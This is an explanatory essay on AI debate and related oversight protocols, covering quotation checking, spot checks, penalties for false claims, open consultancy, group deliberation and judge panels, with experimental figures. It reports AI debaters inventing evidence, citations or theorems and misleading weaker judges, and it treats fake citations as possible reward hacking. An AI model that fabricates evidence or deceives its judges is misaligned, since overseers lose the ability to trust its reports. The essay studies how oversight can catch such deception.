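In AI debates about a hidden story, software that has only the text replaces the experimenter who knows the answer. In the experiments of Khan and colleagues, a debater marks a passage as a quotation. The software searches the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels the quotation as verified if it finds one and unverified if it doesn't. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotations.

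A debater therefore can't pass off an invented line as part of the story if the judge follows the instructions. But anything outside the quotation marks goes unchecked, and AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without checked quotations, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. This helps explain why their AI judges did worst with arguments alone.

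A match proves only that the words are in the story. If a character tells the police "I was at home all night" and later confesses to a burglary, the first line still matches, but it is misleading about what happened. The software can't detect this, so the judge needs an opponent to quote the confession. Lone consultants had no opponent, so they could quote selectively.

Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly used the quotations to decide. Yet in 25% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the judge had misread the debate or missed important evidence. In 26%, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required a large inference or a guess beyond the text. A character's motive, for example, may be clear from the whole story but not from any single sentence. Some debates had more than one of these problems.

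In a study by Carro and colleagues, debate also helped human judges who had no checked quotations, but the debaters were models trained to be truthful. The researchers had to tell the models to keep to their assigned positions, or they might have moved towards the same one. Models trained to win might be more likely to invent evidence, as the critic in the DeepMind experiments did when it faced a weakened judge.

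Kenton, Janzer and colleagues gave their judge a stricter rule for the proposer's solutions. The proposer could use facts from an ordinary undergraduate mathematics course without proof. If it cited a more advanced result without proving it in full, the judge had to mark the solution incorrect, because the result might not exist and nobody in the debate could search for it. The rule removes any benefit from inventing a theorem, but it also penalises a correct solution that cites a real one without proving it.

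### Sources outside the debate

Most real questions have no single text to search. In the COVID-19 debates, Rahman and colleagues told the debaters to mark their evidence and give the web address of its source. In principle, a judge could then look up the claim, but would have to check that the source exists and that it supports the claim.

Software struggles with both tasks. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), automatic checks of citations written by AI models matched human labels on only 46% of a sample. The software could not distinguish an invented work from one missing from its databases, and it could not assess whether a real work supported the claim. The researchers gave 31,980 doubtful citations to a model that could search the web. They did not re-examine the citations the software had confirmed as real, so a real source cited for a claim it does not contain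 would still pass the check.

Courts have the same problem, even though lawyers have opponents and can face penalties. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) counts more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations and finds that the number is still growing. Lawyers, clerks and judges mostly check citations by hand, and newer models make this harder by citing more cases per document, including more obscure ones.

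This growth doesn't prove that fines are useless, since more lawyers now use AI and there might have been even more invented cases without the fines. Many of the lawyers also didn't know the cases were invented. A penalty for lying can't deter somebody who believes the statement, though it may encourage them to check it first.

### When a few checks do harm

A judge who can check only some claims has to choose which ones, and a small experiment from 2026 suggests that this can make verdicts worse. The experiment used three invented worlds, each described in about a page, and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was either another copy of the same model or a much smaller one with 8 billion parameters. The judge could not read the description, but it could ask another copy of the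 larger model whether the text supported a particular claim, and that copy answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

With three debates per question, each figure below covers 318 debates, except the last, which covers 39.

| Checks allowed | Larger judge wrong | Smaller judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

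The larger judge made four to five times as many mistakes with one or two checks as with none. In about 60% of the verdicts that changed from right to wrong, the checker had rejected a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, and the checker answered "no" instead of "not addressed". In about 80% of its new mistakes, the smaller judge confirmed something true but irrelevant that the dishonest debater had said, then took this as a sign that the whole argument was sound.

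Checks can't make a judge less accurate on average if the judge knows how reliable they are and gives them the right weight. Suppose a judge is 98% sure which debater is honest, and a checker rejects 14% of honest debaters' claims and 50% of dishonest debaters' claims. If the checker rejects a claim by the debater the judge trusts, the judge should still be about 93% sure that debater is honest, so a judge who changes sides after that one rejection gives the checker far too much weight.

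The experiment is weak evidence about debate in general. It used only three worlds and one family of fairly weak models. The larger judge was already right 98% of the time without any checks, so checks could hardly have improved its accuracy. The increase in the smaller judge's mistakes was mostly small enough to be due to chance. The perfect score with 20 checks came from only 39 debates, so the true error rate could still be several per cent.

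This resembles the result with human subjects on hard problems, where checking half the time without a fine also seemed to do harm. But those subjects couldn't choose what to check, and the experimenter never made a mistake. Larger experiments that vary how much a judge can check are hard to find. A better test would use debaters persuasive enough to fool the judge fairly often, and would measure the checker's error rate so the judge could account for it.

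### What a perjury rule would need

A penalty deters a lie when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain from lying. The average lie in the mathematics experiment was worth about $2.75, so a $3 penalty is enough if every lie is caught. If only one in 100 is caught, the penalty has to exceed $275. No penalty is large enough if nobody can ever establish that the statement was false.

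Boudreau and McCubbins compare their penalties to perjury law and to an expert's loss of reputation, but they had an answer key, so they caught every lie they looked for. A court often establishes a lie only later, from a document or another witness. An AI developer can do something similar with claims that can only be checked later, such as forecasts, and with claims that are expensive to check. The developer could have specialists examine a random sample of debates, then impose a large penalty for each false claim they find.

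Penalties for false statements fail where debate is most needed, when the debaters know more than anyone who could check them later. The checkers will then miss some false claims and reject some true ones. Suppose they reject 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones, and a debater loses 10 points for each rejected claim. On average, a debater loses 6 points for making a false claim and 2 for making a true one. An honest debater would therefore do better to leave out a surprising but true claim that would gain only one point. Raising the penalty deters more false claims, but also more true ones.

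Perjury law punishes only statements that the witness knows to be false, which protects witnesses who make honest mistakes. It is hard to prove what a model believed, so a developer might have to penalise every false statement, including honest mistakes. Asking debaters for probabilities, as Barnes and Christiano proposed, would let an uncertain debater express doubt and lose less if it turned out to be wrong. But someone would still have to find out whether a claim was true to score the probability given for it.

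In debate training without an answer key, the main penalty for lying is losing the debate. For a lie to be penalized, the opponent has to notice it and the judge has to believe the accusation. A judge who repeats a critic's objections without checking them will also punish true statements. People may be more honest than their payments give them reason to be, as the subjects facing a $1 penalty seem to have been. Training a model only to win gives it no reason to tell the truth when lying would work better.

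## Assigned sides, free choice of side and joint deliberation

Debaters in courts, tournaments and most AI experiments have to defend an assigned side. A debater assigned a wrong answer can win only by misleading the judge.

If one of the two answers on offer is right, assigning sides guarantees that a debater argues for it, even if both debaters would have chosen the wrong one on their own. But one debater may then have to argue against what it believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs. The questions were matters of opinion, so the experiment did not measure accuracy. On factual questions, this difference in persuasiveness would help a judge only if the models' beliefs were mostly right and training to win did not remove the difference.

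### Letting the adviser choose

In open consultancy, a lone adviser chooses which answer to defend. In open debate, one debater chooses and the other must take the opposite side. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues studied the first two formats using existing sessions, selecting those in which the adviser was assigned the answer it would have chosen anyway. That answer was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions with images. An assigned adviser is right only half the time. This simulates a worst case in which people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, but it makes one-sided advice look worse than it usually would in practice.

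In the hypothetical example below, a judge rules on 100 questions and believes a lone adviser 90% of the time, whether the adviser is right or wrong.

| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser with an assigned answer | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% |
| Adviser who chooses | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74% |
| Open debate | 60 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 74% |

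Letting the adviser choose which side to argue raises accuracy by 24 points, although the judge is no better at spotting mistakes. Adding an opponent then leaves accuracy unchanged but reduces the number of wrong answers the judge accepts from 18 to 6.

The real results were similar. Judges found an adviser that chose its own side about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. In open debate, they were slightly worse at accepting correct choices but much better at rejecting wrong ones. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate on tasks with a hidden text. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy. A developer who only wants answers might therefore prefer open consultancy, while one who uses the verdicts as rewards has more reason to prefer open debate.

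Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that letting an adviser choose its side can work even if the adviser wants to mislead. The developer rewards the adviser for being convincing. Suppose the judge would give the best case for the truth a 70% chance of being right, and the best case for the falsehood 60%. The adviser then gets more reward by arguing for the truth. An adviser with a randomly assigned side has to argue for the falsehood half the time, and the judge, who has no other case to compare it with, may well believe it.

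Assigned sides can also discourage a model from working a problem out. If the answer depends on a long calculation, a debater who calculates in front of the judge may find that the result supports the other side. An adviser who can choose a side after seeing the result doesn't run this risk.

The argument fails if the false case is the more convincing one. A misleading adviser who is free to choose a side can then argue for the wrong answer every time, whereas one assigned a side at random argues for the right answer half the time. One reader thought this likely when the judge isn't an expert, because they might find a proof that √3 is rational as plausible as a proof that it is irrational. In a debate, the judge sees both proofs and each side can attack the other's. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable models, but thought only experiments could show when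 this begins to matter.

Another reader worried that judges would stop checking an adviser who was usually right. Roger suggests having the judge score each argument as if the side had been assigned at random, so that the judge gives no weight to the adviser's choice of side.

### Facts that only one member knows

The informed parties could also drop their sides and discuss the question until they agree. Psychologists have studied such discussions in human groups for decades and found that they often lead to poor decisions, even when everyone wants the best one.

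Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose between three invented candidates for student president. They gave candidate A eight attributes that other students had rated as good, and B and C four each, so the facts best supported A, though an election has no correct winner. In some groups, everyone read all the facts. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, and no two members had the same two. These groups could still have reconstructed A's full profile by talking.

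This arrangement is called a hidden profile. When everyone had all the facts, 83% of groups chose A. When the facts were scattered, groups tended to choose whichever candidate had the most support before the discussion. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises Lu and colleagues' later meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information.

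Stasser and Titus's explanation is based partly on how many members know each fact. If each of four members mentions 30% of what they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. Members also tend to recall and mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer. The discussion therefore mostly repeats the facts that misled them.

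Disagreement makes this less likely. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose one of four job candidates. Groups whose members all first preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups that began divided found the right candidate significantly more often, even if nobody had first preferred that candidate. Klocke (2007) adds that groups were more likely to succeed if they brought up and repeated more information. An opponent who doesn't know the truth can therefore still help a group reach it, by giving the others a reason to go through more of the facts.

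### Assigned and sincere dissent

A group with no dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate to attack the plan the group favours. In dialectical inquiry, a second party instead builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis concluded that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an unchallenged expert, but found less support for dialectical inquiry.

Devil's advocacy also seems to help with hidden profiles. In the *Uncovering hidden profiles* experiment, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, although they also had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the profile is harder to uncover, according to the paper. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues found that an advocacy procedure brought out more of the facts that everyone knew and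 more of those that only one member knew.

Sincere dissent appears to work better than assigned dissent. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported that people came up with more and better solutions after hearing someone who really disagreed with them than after hearing a devil's advocate. The study measured the quality of people's ideas rather than how often a judge was right, so the result may not apply to verdicts.

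When a critic is free to agree, its choice to object is itself evidence that something is wrong. If the rules require it to object, the judge has to rely entirely on its reasons. A sincere dissenter may also know something the others don't, while a devil's advocate may only be looking for an argument to make.

Discussion works best when the right answer can be demonstrated. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who studies reasoning, and his colleagues have found that a group member with the right answer to a logical problem can often convince the rest by explaining it, even if they are confident in their own answers. A hidden profile is harder because no single fact settles the question, so a member who mentions one of A's good points has not shown that A is the best candidate.

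### Experts who try to agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compares debate with a discussion in which two AI experts try to find the right answer together. Both experts first answer a question independently, then read each other's arguments and look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. At each turn, an expert can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model gives the verdict. In the debates, both experts must defend their original answers for all five turns, so even an expert that is wrong began with an answer it had reached itself.

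The researchers used 620 graduate-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two experts had been right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows the percentage of right answers, averaged over both judges and three sets of questions.

| Experts | Judge alone | Better expert alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
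| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Average | 19.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Debate did badly. One of the two experts was always right, so a judge choosing between them at random would have been right half the time. Debate was also less accurate than double consultancy in eight of the twelve combinations of experts, judge and question set. On balance, letting the experts argue seems to have made these judges less accurate.

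Collaboration beat debate in ten of the twelve combinations. On average it was slightly less accurate than always trusting the better expert, but a judge may not know which expert that is. On a smaller sample in which each expert was right about half the time, collaboration beat debate in eleven of the twelve combinations. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking reached 75–77% accuracy on one set of questions in that sample. Trusting either expert would have given about 50%, so the discussion helped the two models find the truth on those questions.

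Collaboration helped stronger judges less. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with collaboration than with debate, but the stronger ones did about three points worse. A judge who can follow an argument may learn something from a disagreement that collaborating experts would have settled between themselves.

### When the experts agree on a mistake

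The experts agreed in at least 96% of the discussions. As judge, GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which they agreed, and its overall accuracy implies that at least 215 of those 605 were wrong. The paper calls a false consensus an "agreement trap". The judge almost never rejected one, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on the experts.

On the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 led the judges to the right answer only about 38% of the time. One of the two always started with the right answer, so the expert that was right must have given way more often than the one that was wrong. GPT-4o was especially easy to sway; 86% of its recorded moves were changes of answer. Double consultancy, in which neither expert could influence the other, led to the right answer about 57% of the time on the same questions.

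The paper also offers a proof that collaboration beats debate when the judge is weak and the experts are well calibrated. If β is the worse of the two experts' Brier scores, both experts reach the right answer at least 1 − 8β of the time. The guarantee disappears once β reaches 0.125, which is half the score of an expert who always reports 50% confidence. The experiment recorded confidence only as 25%, 50% or 75%, so the best possible score was 0.0625, which guarantees a right answer only 50% of the time. When experts kept or adopted a wrong answer, their scores were between 0.41 and 0.55. The experiment did find gains from collaboration, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

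The experiment left out questions on which both experts made the same mistake. In real use, the experts would agree on those immediately and the judge would hear no objection. An assigned opponent could show the judge another answer, though somebody would have to know which answer to assign.

The researchers also assume that the experts follow instructions and reason reliably. They say that a dishonest expert would be a similar problem for both protocols, but it could be worse for collaboration. A dishonest expert who persuades the honest one to give way removes the judge's only warning, whereas in a debate the honest expert keeps objecting until the end. Human groups face a version of this problem too, as Toma and Butera point out in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, because members often have competitive as well as cooperative motives, which can affect what they choose to share.

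### Several judges after one debate

Judges can deliberate too, as juries do, or vote without discussion. Voting can miss what a discussion would reveal. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (2021) gives an example in which three people all know two incriminating facts about a suspect, and each also knows a different fact that points to innocence. Each person has more evidence of guilt than of innocence, so all three vote guilty. If they talked, they would find three facts for innocence and two for guilt.

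Judges who have all read the same debate have no private evidence of this kind, so discussion adds less. Carro and colleagues tested this with some of the 507 people in their study. Among the 92 people who each judged one debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 changed from a wrong answer to the right one and 4 did the reverse. Among the 80 people who heard a single adviser, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

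Another 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, for three to ten minutes. The debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, and after the discussion it was 62.2%. Six people switched to the right answer during the discussion, and seven switched away from it. A further 105 people discussed the debate with two AI models, each assigned an answer to defend. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, an increase that could be due to chance.

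The researchers also sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes, without letting them talk. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident voters raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%. Most of this improvement probably came from the debate. Three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time will have a correct majority 65% of the time, so voting added about as much as one would expect.

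AI judges corrected themselves less reliably. The researchers instructed some of them to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. After the debate, their accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without such instructions, the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Correct and mistaken majorities

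Carro and colleagues tested whether AI judges who deliberate settle on the correct answer or on the majority's. They built panels of three or seven judges and gave each judge a correct or a mistaken belief. For every debate, judges with the correct belief outnumbered the others by one on one panel (two to one, or four to three) and were outnumbered by one on another. Only one judge's belief differed between the two panels, and the judges spoke in the same order on both. The judges read the debate, answered, discussed it for three rounds and answered again.

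On some panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. Other panels had a mix of five models, and their judges were given different personal backgrounds. The table shows how often judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion.

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who adopted the right answer | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after discussion |
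|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% | 51.1% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% | 50.5% | 48.1% |
| Three mixed | 18.7% | 25.8% | 59.9% | 63.1% |
| Seven mixed | 11.1% | 27.8% | 61.3% | 64.3% |

In panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. In mixed panels they gave up a wrong answer more often, though with three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel could be due to chance. In the seven-judge mixed panels, the debate slightly lowered accuracy, and the discussion then raised it from 58.3% to 64.3%. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change its final accuracy.

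Judges mostly moved towards the majority. In panels of three copies, 25.1% of minority judges changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of majority judges. When the panel had to agree on a verdict, these figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Requiring agreement also lowered overall accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The loss came from panels with a correct majority, which were right 92.6% of the time before the discussion and 81.9% after it.

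A single mistaken judge therefore sometimes won over two correct ones. The instructions may be partly responsible. They told judges to answer from their assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A mistaken judge may have held out because it was following the first instruction, much as a debater defends an assigned side. The mixed panels differed in both models and personal backgrounds, so the experiment can't show which difference made deliberation more useful.
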